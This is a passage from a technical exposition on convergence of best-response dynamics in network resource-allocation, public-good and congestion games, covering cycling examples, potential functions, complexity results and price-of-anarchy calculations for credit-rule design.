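The sorted list fails at the fourth move, when agent 2 takes $c$ and goes from 1 to 1.5. Agent 3, which also stores $c$, falls from 2 to 1, below agent 2's new level. This can happen only because agent 2 ranks $c$ first and agent 3 ranks it second.

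The ring does have equilibria. Each of the four agents gets 2 if they all store their second choices and 1.5 if they all store their favourites. The second equilibrium is also worse for the outer agents, since each then has a neighbour with the same resource.

### When loops cannot happen

Pacifici and Dán prove that best responses never cycle on a complete network, where everyone is linked to everyone else, whatever the number of slots. The proof is short when each player has one slot.

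- In the loop, no agent gives up a resource that it alone stores for one that somebody else stores. Such a swap would mean that the old resource at full worth is below the new one at reduced worth. The old one could then never be the agent's best response again, and a loop requires the agent to come back to it.
- No agent gives up a duplicate for a resource that nobody stores. This would add one to the number of different resources in the network, and the only kind of swap that lowers this number is the one just excluded.
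- So every swap goes from a duplicate to a duplicate, or from a sole copy to a resource nobody stores. The discount is the same before and after. The agent must be moving to a resource that it values more, and it can't keep climbing its own ranking and return to where it began.

The second step works only in the complete network, because in other networks a resource that no neighbour stores may still be stored by someone else. In the ring of four, agent 3 switches from $d$, which its outer neighbour also has, to $c$, which none of its neighbours has. But agent 6 already has $c$, so the number of different resources in the network stays at four.

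Loops are also impossible on any network if $\delta_i=0$ for everyone, which is the case of providers who can use each other's caches as cheaply as their own. A resource that a neighbour stores is then worth nothing, so an agent only ever takes up resources that no neighbour has. That hurts nobody. The mover gains, nobody else loses, and the total worth rises at every move. (Agents must not also make changes that gain them nothing, since such changes could hurt a neighbour.)

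Best-response dynamics can therefore cycle only when players value resources differently, some players are not linked to each other, and a resource keeps some value for a player whose neighbour already stores it.

### From any start there is a way out

Every agent $i$ can guarantee itself $\delta_i$ times the worth of its favourite resource by storing that resource, whatever its neighbours do. When each agent has one slot, this gives a simple proof that some sequence of best responses leads from any allocation to an equilibrium.

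In stage one, only agents below their guaranteed level move. If a mover's best response is a resource that a neighbour stores, that resource must be the mover's favourite, because any other shared resource would be worth less. An agent that stores its favourite is never below its guaranteed level and does not move again in this stage, so each agent takes up its favourite at most once. Every other move takes up a resource that no neighbour stores, so it pushes no other agent below its guaranteed level and reduces the number of agents below theirs. The stage must therefore end.

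In the second stage, every agent has at least its guaranteed level, and agents may move in any order. No agent can gain by taking up a resource that a neighbour stores, so each move takes up a resource that no neighbour has. The mover gains and nobody loses, so every agent stays at or above its guaranteed level and the same argument applies to the next move. The gains can't go on forever, and when they stop, the allocation is an equilibrium.

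This also proves that an equilibrium exists, since we can simply start with every agent storing its favourite and go straight to stage two.

With several slots, the same start (each agent $i$ stores its $K_i$ favourites) gives a bound on the number of moves. An agent's first best response replaces at most $K_i$ resources. After that, anything it would rather have is in some neighbour's slots, and those held at most $\sum_{j\in N(i)}K_j$ different resources at that moment, where $N(i)$ is the set of neighbours of $i$. The agent can take up each of these once, after the neighbours have dropped it. If it later gives the resource up again, that is for something better, and it never wants it back. Added up over all agents, this is at most

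$$\sum_i K_i+\sum_i\sum_{j\in N(i)}K_j$$

replacements. For 100 agents with five slots and ten neighbours each, this is $500+5{,}000=5{,}500$. The number of resources does not appear in the formula, so a catalogue of a million files is no worse than one of a hundred. When $\delta_i=0$ for everyone, the bound holds from any starting allocation and for any order of moves, because everyone is then at or above the guaranteed level of 0 from the beginning.

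For arbitrary starting allocations, Pacifici and Dán prove only that some finite sequence of best responses reaches an equilibrium when each agent has one slot, and they do not bound its length. Game theorists call such games weakly acyclic. This guarantee is much weaker than the one for the replication game, where every sequence of moves ends.

### Fixed and random order

In the eight-agent example, whether the dynamics settle depends on the order of moves. Suppose the ring agents start from $(a,b,d,a)$ and take turns in the order 1, 2, 3, 4. Agent 1 takes $b$, agent 2 takes $c$, and after these two moves every agent has their favourite resource. If they instead take turns in the order 4, 3, 2, 1, and agents with no reason to switch pass, they repeat the loop in the table forever.

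A fixed order of play is therefore risky. Heinrich, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games*, found the same for games in general by drawing payoffs at random. When players take turns in a fixed cycle, the share of games in which best responses reach a pure equilibrium shrinks towards zero as the games get larger. With a random order, they reach one in almost all large games that have one. In games with a potential function, the order doesn't affect whether play settles.

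One reason may be that best responses rarely get stuck where they cannot reach an equilibrium. *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games* (2026) recounts a result for random games with more players than choices per player. Among such games that have a pure equilibrium, in all but an exponentially small fraction, best responses can lead from any state that is not an equilibrium to every pure equilibrium. But a random game has no network or neighbours, so these results are only suggestive for the game here.

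In Pacifici and Dán's game with one slot each, if a randomly chosen agent moves each time, there is always some chance that the next choices follow a path to equilibrium. This chance keeps recurring, so the agents eventually settle with probability one. The argument gives almost no information about how long this takes, since the probability of drawing one particular sequence of 100 movers among 100 agents is $10^{-200}$.

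On the ring we can do much better than that. In the starting allocation, two agents have their favourites and two have their second choices. Exactly two agents want to switch: one switch would raise the number of favourites by one, and the other would lower it by one. If we choose between them at random, the number of favourites goes up or down with equal probability at each move until it reaches 0 or 4, which takes four moves on average. A ring of $N$ such agents that starts with one block of $N/2$ agents holding their favourites and another holding their second choices needs $N^2/4$ moves on average, or 2,500 for a ring of 100.

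Ackermann and Röglin (2008), in *On the Convergence Time of the Best Response Dynamics*, analysed a game of this kind in which each player chooses between two resources. The delay on a resource grows with its number of users, in a way that differs from player to player. We can draw the game as a graph, with resources as points and each player as a line joining the two resources it can choose. If the graph is a tree with $n$ resources, best responses cannot cycle and end within $2n^2$ steps, whatever order the players move in. If the graph is a ring, best responses can cycle, but they end after an average of the order of $n^2$ steps if players move in random order.

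For more complicated games of this kind, Ackermann and Röglin conjecture that the average time can grow faster than any polynomial. The number of conflicts (resources with two users or with none) can only fall on a ring, but it can rise again in other games. Ackermann and Röglin could not prove the conjecture, but they constructed a family of games whose running times in simulations looked super-polynomial. No comparable result seems to exist for Pacifici and Dán's game, so nobody knows whether random order is fast there.

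### Moving at the same time

Taking turns requires someone to track whose turn it is, which is awkward in a large network. Without turns, two linked agents with the same resource can switch back and forth together forever, as in the replication game.

Simultaneous switches can cause trouble only between neighbours. Two agents that aren't linked don't affect each other's values, so switching together has the same result as switching one after the other. Any guarantee that holds for single moves in every order therefore also holds when groups of agents with no links between them move together. This would not work in the replication game, because a switch there can change the radius of an agent several steps away.

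Pacifici and Dán use the fact that only neighbours matter to speed up play. They colour the network so that neighbours have different colours, then let all agents of one colour move at once, one colour after another. If no agent has more than 10 neighbours, 11 colours are always enough. In a network of 87 agents, every agent has then had a turn after at most 11 steps, instead of 87. With more links the network needs more colours and the advantage shrinks. It disappears on a complete network, where every agent needs its own colour.

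Grouping doesn't remove loops, though. Suppose agents 1 and 3 of the eight-agent example alternate with agents 2 and 4, each pair moving together. From $(a,b,d,a)$ the ring goes to $(b,b,c,a)$, $(b,c,c,d)$, $(a,c,d,d)$ and back to $(a,b,d,a)$. The agents make the same eight moves as before, in half the time.

Pacifici and Dán measured the speed-up by simulating 87 agents with five slots each on random networks in which every pair of agents is linked with the same probability. They simulated 160 networks for each probability. All average times stayed below 1,800 steps, and taking turns by colour was much faster than single moves, especially on networks with few links. The time for single moves dropped suddenly when the network became complete.

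They ran the simulation once with costs for which $\delta=0$ and once with costs for which loops are possible, and the results hardly differed. But the second set of costs was 1.9 for an agent's own copy, 2 for a neighbour's and 10 for an outside one, which makes $\delta$ only about 0.012. With these costs, an agent would take up a resource held by a neighbour only if it valued that resource more than 81 times as highly as the alternatives. Every loop needs such a move, because otherwise no agent ever loses anything. We can therefore learn little from the simulations about groups in which a neighbour's copy is much more expensive than one's own.

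### Agents that colour themselves

The colouring must be found first. If there are $\Delta + 1$ colours, where $\Delta$ is the largest number of neighbours any agent has, the agents can find it without a coordinator.

In *A note on the network coloring game*, Fryganiotis, Papavassiliou and Pelekis (2021) describe a game in which all agents pick a colour at the same time, see what their neighbours picked, and pick again. An agent whose colour differs from all its neighbours' colours is happy and keeps its colour for good. This is a special case of the resource game, with one slot, equal values and $\delta=0$.

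Chaudhuri, Chung and Jamall had earlier proposed a strategy in which each unhappy agent chooses at random among the colours that none of its neighbours is using. With at least $\Delta+2$ colours, this settles with high probability in a number of rounds proportional to $\log n$. With $\Delta+1$ colours it can fail on a triangle. Suppose two agents are red and the third is blue. Only green is free for the red agents, so both turn green. Then only red is free, so both turn red again.

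Fryganiotis and colleagues change the rule so that an unhappy agent may also keep its colour. The two red agents now each choose between red and green, and half of the time they choose differently. With this rule, $\Delta+1$ colours are enough, and the expected number of rounds still grows only like $\log n$.

The bound of $\frac{2}{\mu}(1+\ln n)$ rounds has a large constant, since $\mu\approx0.000105$. For a thousand agents it is about 150,000 rounds. The two agents on the triangle need two rounds on average, and the bound is surely far too high for ordinary networks as well. The theorem does show that the number of rounds grows at most logarithmically with $n$.

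Diamanti, Fryganiotis and colleagues, in *On the Minimum Collisions Assignment Problem in Interdependent Networked Systems*, treat the case of fewer colours, which is closer to radio networks, where channels may be scarce. With $\Delta-s$ colours, an agent counts as happy if at most $s+2$ neighbours have its colour. Unhappy agents again choose among the colours their neighbours don't use. For fixed $s$ this too settles in a number of rounds proportional to $\log n$, and at most $n(s+2)/2$ linked pairs end up with the same colour. However, the constant is so large that the bound on rounds already exceeds $10^{32}$ for $s=1$, which makes it meaningless in practice.

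### Sharing the effort instead of the slots

So far each agent has chosen from a list. In a public-good game on a network, each agent instead chooses how much effort to make, and its neighbours benefit from that effort. In a block of flats, for example, a well-heated flat warms the ones next to it, so the neighbours can turn their heating down. Misiak and Dziubiński (2026), in *Convergence rates of random-order best-response dynamics in public good games on networks*, studied how long such agents take to settle.

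Agent $i$ chooses an effort $x_i$ between 0 and 1. Its best response is

$$x_i=\max\Bigl(0,\;1-s\sum_{j\in N(i)}x_j\Bigr),$$

where $s$, between 0 and 1, measures how well a neighbour's effort replaces one's own. An agent whose neighbours do enough makes no effort at all. At each step one randomly chosen agent plays its best response, and $n$ steps make a round.

This game has a potential function, so best responses cannot cycle, but play may approach an equilibrium in ever smaller steps without reaching it. For two linked agents, the equilibrium effort is $1/(1+s)$ each, and each turn multiplies the remaining error by $s$. Reducing the error a thousandfold takes about 10 turns for $s=0.5$ and nearly 700 for $s=0.99$. At $s=1$ they settle at once, because any two efforts that add up to 1 are then an equilibrium.

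On larger networks, the speed of convergence near a stable equilibrium depends on the agents who are still making an effort. Let $\lambda$ be the smallest eigenvalue of the adjacency matrix of the network these agents form, which has a 1 for every linked pair and a 0 elsewhere. The error is multiplied by roughly $e^{-(1+s\lambda)}$ each round. Since $\lambda$ is negative, convergence is very slow when $s$ is just below $1/|\lambda|$ and stops at that value.

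The eigenvalues of the whole network alone do not determine how fast play settles, however. A five-agent star has the same eigenvalues as a four-agent ring plus one isolated agent, so both networks have a critical value of $\frac12$. Misiak and Dziubiński found that play slows down sharply near $\frac12$ on the ring but not on the star. On the star, the centre has already stopped making an effort by then, and the four outer agents, who are not linked to one another, have nothing left to adjust.

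Long delays can come from what Misiak and Dziubiński call reshuffles. Suppose five agents in a row start at zero effort, with $s=0.99$, and agents 2 and 4 happen to move first. Each chooses 1, so agent 3 does nothing. Agents 1 and 2 then slowly even out their efforts at about 0.5025 each, as do agents 4 and 5. For hundreds of rounds, play seems to be settling there. But at these efforts agent 3 gets slightly too little from its neighbours, so once the pairs are close enough to 0.5025, it starts to make an effort. Its neighbours cut back in response, and the row ends up at $(1,0,1,0,1)$. About 21 percent of 10,000 simulated runs were slow in this way, and the rest settled quickly.

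One reshuffle can also trigger another. Misiak and Dziubiński link many such rows so that each row disturbs the next when it reaches its equilibrium. They prove that, for any $s$ between about 0.618 and 1, a suitable choice of network can make the expected time until the set of active agents stops changing arbitrarily long.

In their simulations of networks with about a hundred agents, the shape of the network had these effects:

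- When $s$ was below the value at which several equilibria become possible, play was usually fast on random networks.
- On long rows there were distinct peaks, at about 0.5, 0.532, 0.555, 0.618 and 1. Each belongs to a block of active agents of a certain length that is just losing its stability. The worst case was a row of 101 agents at $s=0.5$, which took between 3,500 and 5,000 rounds.
- For $s$ above 0.618, the active agents at a stable equilibrium form separate groups in which everyone is linked to everyone else, and play is slow mainly as $s$ approaches 1.
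- Between these ranges, on random networks, the set of active agents kept changing with little visible pattern. In one run with five neighbours per agent and $s=0.35$, most efforts were close to their final values after about 100 rounds, but the last agent to start or stop did so around round 300.

Stopping the dynamics when no agent can gain much is therefore sometimes premature. In the row of five, agent 3 would raise its effort from 0 to only about 0.005 once the two pairs have evened out. A simulation with a coarse stopping rule would record this state as an equilibrium, and agents who ignore such small changes would stay there, but the remaining moves lead to an equilibrium in which a different set of agents exerts effort.

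## Resources whose value falls as more agents choose them

In a congestion game, each additional user makes a resource worse for everyone using it, and the effect depends only on the number of users. Drivers who share roads are the usual example. In the games where only neighbours matter, a resource becomes less useful to an agent when one neighbour has a copy, but copies held by more neighbours make no further difference.

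Each agent has a list of allowed choices, and each choice is a set of resources, such as the links of a route. If $t$ agents use resource $r$, each of them experiences a delay of $d_r(t)$. An agent's cost is the sum of the delays of the resources it uses.

Duplicates have a different effect in a congestion game than in the replication game. Suppose agent $j$ stores a film and its neighbour $i$ then stores it too. In the replication game $j$ loses nothing, and other agents near $i$ can now fetch the film from closer by. The second copy wastes a slot, because $j$ could fetch the film from $i$ and store something else. In a congestion game $j$ is worse off as soon as $i$ chooses the same resource, and nobody else gains. If $i$ later leaves, the remaining users are better off, whereas in the replication game the agents who fetched the film from $i$ are worse off.

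### Rosenthal's potential

In 1973 Rosenthal proved that selfish moves in a congestion game always come to a stop. Let $n_r$ be the number of agents that use resource $r$. His potential function adds up the delays that the first, second and later users of each resource would have met on arrival:

$$\phi=\sum_r\bigl(d_r(1)+d_r(2)+\dots+d_r(n_r)\bigr).$$

Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar (2004), in *The Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibria*, give an example with three agents, $A$, $B$ and $C$, who each choose a route from $S$ to $T$. The routes are $SXT$, $SYT$ and $SXYT$, and the delays are as follows:

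| Users of the link | $SX$ | $SY$ | $XY$ | $XT$ | $YT$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Two | 3 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Three | 5 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 6 |

Suppose $A$ takes $SXYT$, $B$ takes $SXT$ and $C$ takes $SYT$. Two selfish moves then lead to an equilibrium.

| Move | Costs of $A$, $B$, $C$ | Potential |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 9, 5, 9 | 18 |
| $C$ switches to $SXT$ | 7, 8, 8 | 17 |
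| $A$ switches to $SYT$ | 5, 6, 6 | 15 |

$C$ moves first, saving 1 and lowering the potential by 1. $A$ then moves, saving 2 and lowering the potential by 2. The total cost stays at 23 after the first move, because $C$ saves 1 and $A$ saves 2 while $B$ loses 3, and it falls to 17 after the second.

Suppose the agents join one at a time, and we add up the delays each one meets on arrival. The sum is $\phi$ whatever the order, because the first user of a resource always meets a delay of $d_r(1)$, the second $d_r(2)$, and so on. If the agent about to switch joins last, the delays it meets on arrival are its actual delays, both before and after the switch, and the other agents' arrival delays stay the same. So the switch changes $\phi$ by exactly as much as it changes that agent's total delay.

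Every congestion game has an exact potential. Fabrikant and colleagues recount Monderer and Shapley's converse, that essentially every game with an exact potential is a congestion game. The replication game has no exact potential, as the example of four agents in a row showed, so it cannot be rewritten as a congestion game.

If the delays are whole numbers, each move lowers $\phi$ by at least 1. With 100 agents, 20 resources and delays of at most 1,000, the agents can make at most two million moves. But a delay of $2^{100}$ takes only 31 digits to write down, and with delays that large the same argument gives a limit of more than $2^{100}$ moves.

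### Choices that change one resource at a time

Ackermann, Röglin and Vöcking (2006), in *On the Impact of Combinatorial Structure on Congestion Games*, remove the dependence on the size of the delays for a large class of games. In the simplest case, each agent picks one resource:

1. Sort all the delays $d_r(t)$ into one list. With $n$ agents and $m$ resources it has $nm$ entries.
2. Replace each delay by its rank in the list, so that the smallest becomes 1, the next smallest 2, and so on. An agent that switches to a lower delay also switches to a lower rank.
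3. Calculate Rosenthal's potential from the ranks. It falls by at least 1 at every move.
4. This potential has $n$ terms of at most $nm$ each, so there are at most $n^2m$ moves.

A hundred agents with 20 resources need at most 200,000 moves, however large the delays are.

The argument extends to agents that choose several resources, provided their allowed sets are the bases of a matroid. This means that the sets are all the same size and that, for any two of them $X$ and $Y$, any resource in $X$ that $Y$ lacks can be replaced with some resource from $Y$ to form another allowed set. One example is the collection of all sets of five resources from a list of 20. Another is the spanning trees of a network, which are the sets of links that connect all its points without forming a cycle.

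Ackermann and colleagues show that every best response in such a game can be split into one-for-one swaps of resources. None of the swaps raises the delay and at least one lowers it, so the ranks fall as well. The bound becomes $n^2m$ times the number of resources in a choice, or a million moves for the hundred agents if each picks five of the 20. The proof needs best responses here because an agent that merely improves might accept a small loss on one resource for a large gain on another, and ranks do not measure the size of either.

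In the replication game each agent also picks a single resource from a list. Yet nobody has proved a polynomial bound on convergence time for three or more resources at arbitrary distances. If long runs exist there, they must come from the distances, since the choices are as simple as possible.

### Choices that trade one resource for two

The rank argument no longer works when an agent can swap one resource for two. Suppose an agent gives up a resource with delay 100 for two with delays 40 and 30, and the three delays rank tenth, seventh and sixth from the smallest in the list. The agent's total delay falls by 30, but the sum of its ranks rises from 10 to 13.

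Ackermann and colleagues prove that whenever the allowed sets are not the bases of a matroid (leaving aside sets that contain a smaller allowed set), some agent has a choice of this one-for-two kind. If there are no limits on how the agents' choices may overlap, such agents can form a binary counter. Each digit is a group of agents, one of which records the digit while another resets the lower digits. A sequence of best responses from one starting state takes the counter through every number up to the largest. A counter with 20 digits passes through more than a million numbers, while the number of agents it needs grows only with the square of the number of digits. Allowing only large improvements doesn't prevent these long sequences, because every move in the counter can cut the mover's delay by any chosen factor, such as 2 or 10.

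Finding an equilibrium can be hard too. To prove this, Ackermann and colleagues turn the search for a flip-optimal split of a weighted graph into two parts into a congestion game:

- Each vertex becomes an agent, and each edge becomes a resource with delay 0 for one user and the edge's weight for two.
- An agent either uses the resources of all its edges or a private resource whose delay is half their total weight.
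- If it uses the edge resources, its cost is the weight of its edges to other agents that do the same. It prefers this exactly when more than half of its edge weight leads to agents on private resources.

The equilibria are therefore exactly the flip-optimal splits, and finding one is PLS-complete. Ackermann and colleagues then turn each agent's two options into two routes through a grid, so the result also holds for routing games in which agents have different endpoints. Fabrikant and colleagues had already proved this for networks with one-way links, using a much longer construction. Their proof also yields games with a starting state from which every sequence of selfish moves to an equilibrium is exponentially long.

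If all agents travel between the same two points, an equilibrium is easy to compute. Fabrikant and colleagues replace each link with $n$ parallel links that carry one agent each and have delays $d(1),d(2),\dots,d(n)$. Sending $n$ agents through this new network with the least total delay minimizes $\phi$, and standard flow algorithms find such a routing quickly. In the three-agent example, the minimum of $\phi$ is 15, its value at the equilibrium the agents reached. But Ackermann and colleagues prove that even in these games, every run of best responses from some starting states takes exponentially many steps to reach an equilibrium.

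The settling time also depends on which equilibria count. In *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games*, Anagnostides, Balcan and colleagues (2026) studied perfect equilibria, which still make sense if every agent has a tiny chance of picking any option by mistake. They constructed games with exact potentials in which best responses reach an ordinary equilibrium quickly but a perfect one only after exponentially many moves. Surprisingly, the reverse is true in other games.

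### Settling for less than an equilibrium

If agents ignore small gains, much depends on whether they all have the same options. Chien and Sinclair (2007), in *Convergence to Approximate Nash Equilibria in Congestion Games*, studied games in which they do, and in which one more user multiplies a resource's delay by at most a factor $\alpha$. An agent may switch only if this cuts its cost by more than a fraction $\varepsilon$, and the agent with the largest relative saving goes first. Play then ends after at most

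$$\frac{n\alpha}{\varepsilon}\,\ln(nC)$$

moves, where $C$ is the highest possible cost of any agent. For 100 agents with $\alpha=2$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $C=1{,}000$, this is about 23,000 moves.

The proof compares the mover with the agent whose cost is highest. If that agent copied the mover's new choice, its cost would be at most $\alpha$ times the mover's new cost. If its current cost were more than $\alpha$ times the mover's, its relative saving would be larger and it would have moved instead. So the mover's cost is at least $1/\alpha$ of the highest cost. The potential is at most the sum of all costs, and therefore at most $n$ times the highest cost, so the mover's cost is at least $\phi/(\alpha n)$ and its move lowers $\phi$ by at least the fraction $\varepsilon/(\alpha n)$.

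A similar bound holds if agents move in any order, as long as each gets a turn regularly. Chien and Sinclair also let each agent have its own threshold for switching. Agents with low thresholds cannot force those with high thresholds to move often, but they can delay a high-threshold agent's last move for exponentially long. Finding an exact equilibrium in these games is PLS-complete, even with $\alpha=2$.

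When agents have different options, ignoring small gains no longer guarantees that they settle quickly. If delays can jump, approximate equilibria are hard to find for any approximation factor that a computer can calculate quickly, according to *Inapproximability of pure Nash equilibria*. Skopalik and Vöcking found games with limited jumps in which some starting states are exponentially many moves away from every approximate equilibrium.

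The total cost can nevertheless become low long before the agents reach an equilibrium. *Fast Convergence to Nearly Optimal Solutions in Potential Games* (Awerbuch, Azar and colleagues) considers agents who have different options and switch only when this cuts their own cost by more than a small percentage. Let $\Delta$ be the sum of what each agent could save by switching alone. If delays grow linearly with the number of users, the total cost is at most $2\Delta$ plus 2.5 times the optimum.

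- If $\Delta$ is small compared with the total cost, that cost is already close to 2.5 times the optimum, which is also the price of anarchy of these games.
- If $\Delta$ is large, some agent can save a lot, and $\phi$ soon falls by a sizeable fraction. This can happen only a limited number of times.

So play reaches a total cost close to 2.5 times the optimum in polynomially many steps, provided every agent gets a turn regularly. The cost may rise afterwards, but at most to about twice that level, because with linear delays it always lies between the potential $\phi$ and $2\phi$, and $\phi$ only falls.

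Agents who take every gain, however small, have no such guarantee. Awerbuch and colleagues construct a game with linear delays in which, after exponentially many best responses, the total cost is still on the order of $\sqrt n/\log n$ times the optimum. There is no comparable example for the replication game, and its known guarantees cover only how close the final allocation is to the optimum.

### Objectives that a planner designs

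In other games, agents choose resources to create value together, such as robots that each pick targets to watch. If $j$ agents choose a resource, it produces $w(j)$ times its worth, where $w$ grows more and more slowly as $j$ increases. In the extreme case, called set covering, only the first agent to choose a resource adds value.

The agents are machines, so a planner can decide what they maximize. The planner fixes a credit rule $u$, and each of the $j$ agents on a resource gets $u(j)$ times the resource's worth. This is a congestion game with credits instead of delays, so Rosenthal's potential applies and selfish play always reaches an equilibrium. In this field, the price of anarchy is the value of the worst equilibrium divided by the optimal value, so it lies between 0 and 1, and higher is better.

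The obvious rule credits each agent with what it adds to the total. In set covering, this means $u(1)=1$ and nothing for a resource that another agent already covers. *Best Response Sequences and Tradeoffs in Submodular Resource Allocation Games* (Konda, Chandan and colleagues, 2024) gives a two-agent example of how this rule can fail. Agent 1 can pick a target worth 1 or one worth 1.1. Agent 2 can pick that same 1.1 target or one worth 0.1. Agent 1 goes first and takes 1.1. Agent 2 would add nothing there, so it takes 0.1. Neither agent then gains by switching, so the total stays at 1.2, while the optimum is 2.1.

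If the agents instead each get half credit for a target they share, agent 2 joins agent 1 on the target worth 1.1, because a credit of 0.55 is more than 0.1. Agent 1's credit falls to 0.55, so it moves to the target worth 1, and the total is 2.1. The rule works because agent 2 gets credit for a choice that at first adds nothing to the total.

### Calculating the price of anarchy

A planner usually has to choose the credit rule before knowing the agents or their options, so the rule must work for every game that may come up. *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation* (Paccagnan, Chandan and Marden, 2018) shows how to calculate a rule's exact price of anarchy with a linear program.

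For each resource, let $a$ be the number of agents that choose it only at an equilibrium, $b$ the number that choose it only in an optimal allocation, and $x$ the number that choose it in both. At the equilibrium, no agent would gain by switching alone to its optimal choice. By switching, each of the $a$ agents would give up the credit $u(a+x)$, and each of the $b$ agents would get $u(a+x+1)$. So the sum of $a\,u(a+x)-b\,u(a+x+1)$ over all resources, weighted by their worth, cannot be negative.

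The worst game is the one that makes the optimal value as large as possible under this condition while the equilibrium value stays at 1. The program thus only has to decide how much worth to put on each combination of $a$, $x$ and $b$. In its dual form, it has just two unknowns, $\lambda\geq0$ and $\mu$, and looks for the smallest $\mu$ such that

$$w(b+x)+\lambda\bigl[a\,u(a+x)-b\,u(a+x+1)\bigr]\leq\mu\,w(a+x)$$

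for all combinations. The price of anarchy is $1/\mu$. For $n$ agents only about $n^2$ of these conditions matter, however many options the agents have.

For set covering with the obvious rule, the case $a=0,x=0,b=1$ requires $\lambda\geq1$, and the case $a=1,x=0,b=1$ requires $\mu\geq1+\lambda$. The best values are $\lambda=1$ and $\mu=2$, so the price of anarchy is $1/2$.

The program can also find the best rule. Since $\lambda$ appears only as a multiplier of $u$, we can treat the products $\lambda u(1),\dots,\lambda u(n)$ as unknowns, which gives $n+1$ unknowns including $\mu$. For two agents in set covering with $\lambda=1$, the second of the two conditions becomes $\mu\geq2-u(2)$, and the case $a=1,x=1,b=0$ requires $\mu\geq1+u(2)$. The smallest $\mu$ that meets both bounds occurs at $u(2)=\frac12$, the half credit of the example, which raises the price of anarchy from $1/2$ to $2/3$.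 As the number of agents grows, the best price of anarchy falls towards $1-1/e\approx0.63$.

### One round against many

A price of anarchy applies only once play has settled, which may take a very long time. Konda and colleagues ask what a rule can guarantee after each agent has chosen once, starting from an empty allocation.

In set covering, if each agent counts only the value of targets that no other agent covers, a single round guarantees at least half of the optimum. Any target that the optimal allocation covers but the agents miss was still uncovered when the agent that should have taken it chose, so that agent chose something worth at least as much. The value the agents miss is therefore at most the value they get. The price of anarchy under this rule is also $1/2$, so equilibria have the same guarantee as a single round. The two guarantees also match in the replication game, where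 the factor is 3 for both the greedy round and equilibria.

More generally, the curvature $C$ measures how far the contribution of additional agents falls. It is 0 if every agent adds as much as the first and 1 if later agents end up adding nothing. The table gives the share of the optimum guaranteed in every game with curvature up to $C$.

| Credit rule | General formula | $C=0.5$ | $C=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
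| What the agent adds, after one round or at an equilibrium | $1/(1+C)$ | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Best rule for one round | $1-C/2$ | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Best rule for equilibria | $1-C/e$ | 0.82 | 0.63 |

Konda and colleagues prove that no rule can guarantee more than $1-C/2$ after any fixed number of rounds, so further rounds do not raise the guarantee. The guarantee for equilibria can still be higher because, for any number of rounds, some game needs more to reach equilibrium.

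A rule that is best for equilibria can do badly at first. In the example with two agents, half credit leaves both agents on the target worth 1.1 after one round. The obvious rule has reached 1.2 by then, and only in the second round does half credit bring the total to 2.1. For set covering, Konda and colleagues calculate the exact trade-off. Suppose a rule guarantees the share $Q$ at equilibria, and let $c=(1-Q)/Q$. Start with $s_0=1$ and work out $s_1,s_2,\dots$ in turn, where $s_j$ is $j\,s_{j-1}-c$, or 0 if that is negative. The most the rule can guarantee after one round is

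$$\frac{1}{1+s_0+s_1+s_2+\dots}.$$

For $Q=0.6$, $c$ is $2/3$, so $s_1=1/3$ and all later terms are 0. The guarantee is then $1/(1+1+\frac13)=3/7$, or about 0.43.

| Guarantee at equilibria | Best possible guarantee after one round |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.43 |
| 0.62 | 0.39 |
| 0.63 | 0.36 |
| 0.632 | 0.33 |
| $1-1/e\approx0.6321$ | 0 |

The last small gain in the long-run guarantee causes by far the largest loss in the guarantee after one round. A planner who gives up a ten-thousandth of the long-run guarantee still keeps a third of the optimum after one round, so there is little reason to use the rule that is best for equilibria alone.

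These are worst cases. Konda and colleagues also simulated 100 random problems with 20 agents and 30 targets, in which each agent on a target succeeds half the time. The three rules differed little on average, and almost nothing changed after the second round.

### Agents that see only some of the others

All these rules assume that agents know how many others have chosen a resource. Singh and Brown (2026), in *Deriving the Pure Price of Anarchy for Networked Resource Allocation Games*, extend the linear program to agents that each observe only some of the others. Some games then have no equilibrium, so the paper's price of anarchy covers only the games that do.

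In set covering, the price of anarchy falls from $1-1/e$ to at most $1/2$ if even one agent cannot see one other agent, whatever rule the planner chooses. Suppose agent 1 cannot see agent 2. Agent 1 can pick either of two targets worth 1 each, and agent 2 can pick only the first. If agent 1 is on the first target, it has no reason to switch, so the agents may cover a total value of 1 instead of 2.

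The loss grows with the number of blind agents, meaning those who see nobody else. If $\kappa$ of the $n$ agents are blind, they may all choose the same target worth 1, although each could have a separate target also worth 1. If one further agent can pick only the crowded target, the total is 1 instead of $\kappa+1$. Singh and Brown prove that if the remaining agents see every visible agent, the price of anarchy is at most $1/(1+\kappa)$, or $1/n$ if all agents are blind. The obvious rule reaches this value if other agents can see at least one of the blind ones. For four agents, one of them blind but visible and one blind and invisible, this gives $1/3$. Their introduction gives $1/2$ for this network, but the example above shows that the value cannot be more than $1/3$.

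Missing information about other agents' choices does less harm when additional agents still add value to a resource. Singh and Brown calculated examples in which a resource chosen by $j$ agents has value proportional to $w(j)=j^d$, where $d=0$ is set covering. With $d=0.75$, the price of anarchy stayed above $1/2$ even when no agent could see any other agent's choice. The best rule for full information also stayed close to the best possible when some agents could not see the others' choices.

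If each additional agent adds at least as much value as the one before, the best price of anarchy is $n/w(n)$ whatever the network, and agents achieve it by ignoring one another. Suppose ten agents each work alone on a project worth 1 and could instead all join an eleventh project that yields $j^2$ for $j$ agents. Together they would produce 100 instead of 10, but the first agent to switch gains nothing, even with better information.

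The limit of $1/2$ applies to a planner who must prepare for every possible game, and a planner who knows the game can do much better. Collins, Hill and Brown (2026), in *Achieving Robust Performance using Minimal Communication in Resource Allocation Games*, study set covering in which each agent picks one resource and follows the obvious rule. They assume that no agent has two options of equal worth and that the agents can all choose different resources.

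The planner first picks an equilibrium of the full-information game in which no two agents share a resource. Agent $i$ then needs to see agent $j$ only if $j$'s resource is among $i$'s options and is worth more than $i$'s own. Collins and colleagues prove that with just these links, the chosen equilibrium is the only one. The agent with the most valuable resource needs no information, because none of its other options is worth more. Each later agent, in decreasing order of resource value, needs to see at most the agents before it. If the agents choose in this order, one round is enough to reach this equilibrium from any starting allocation.

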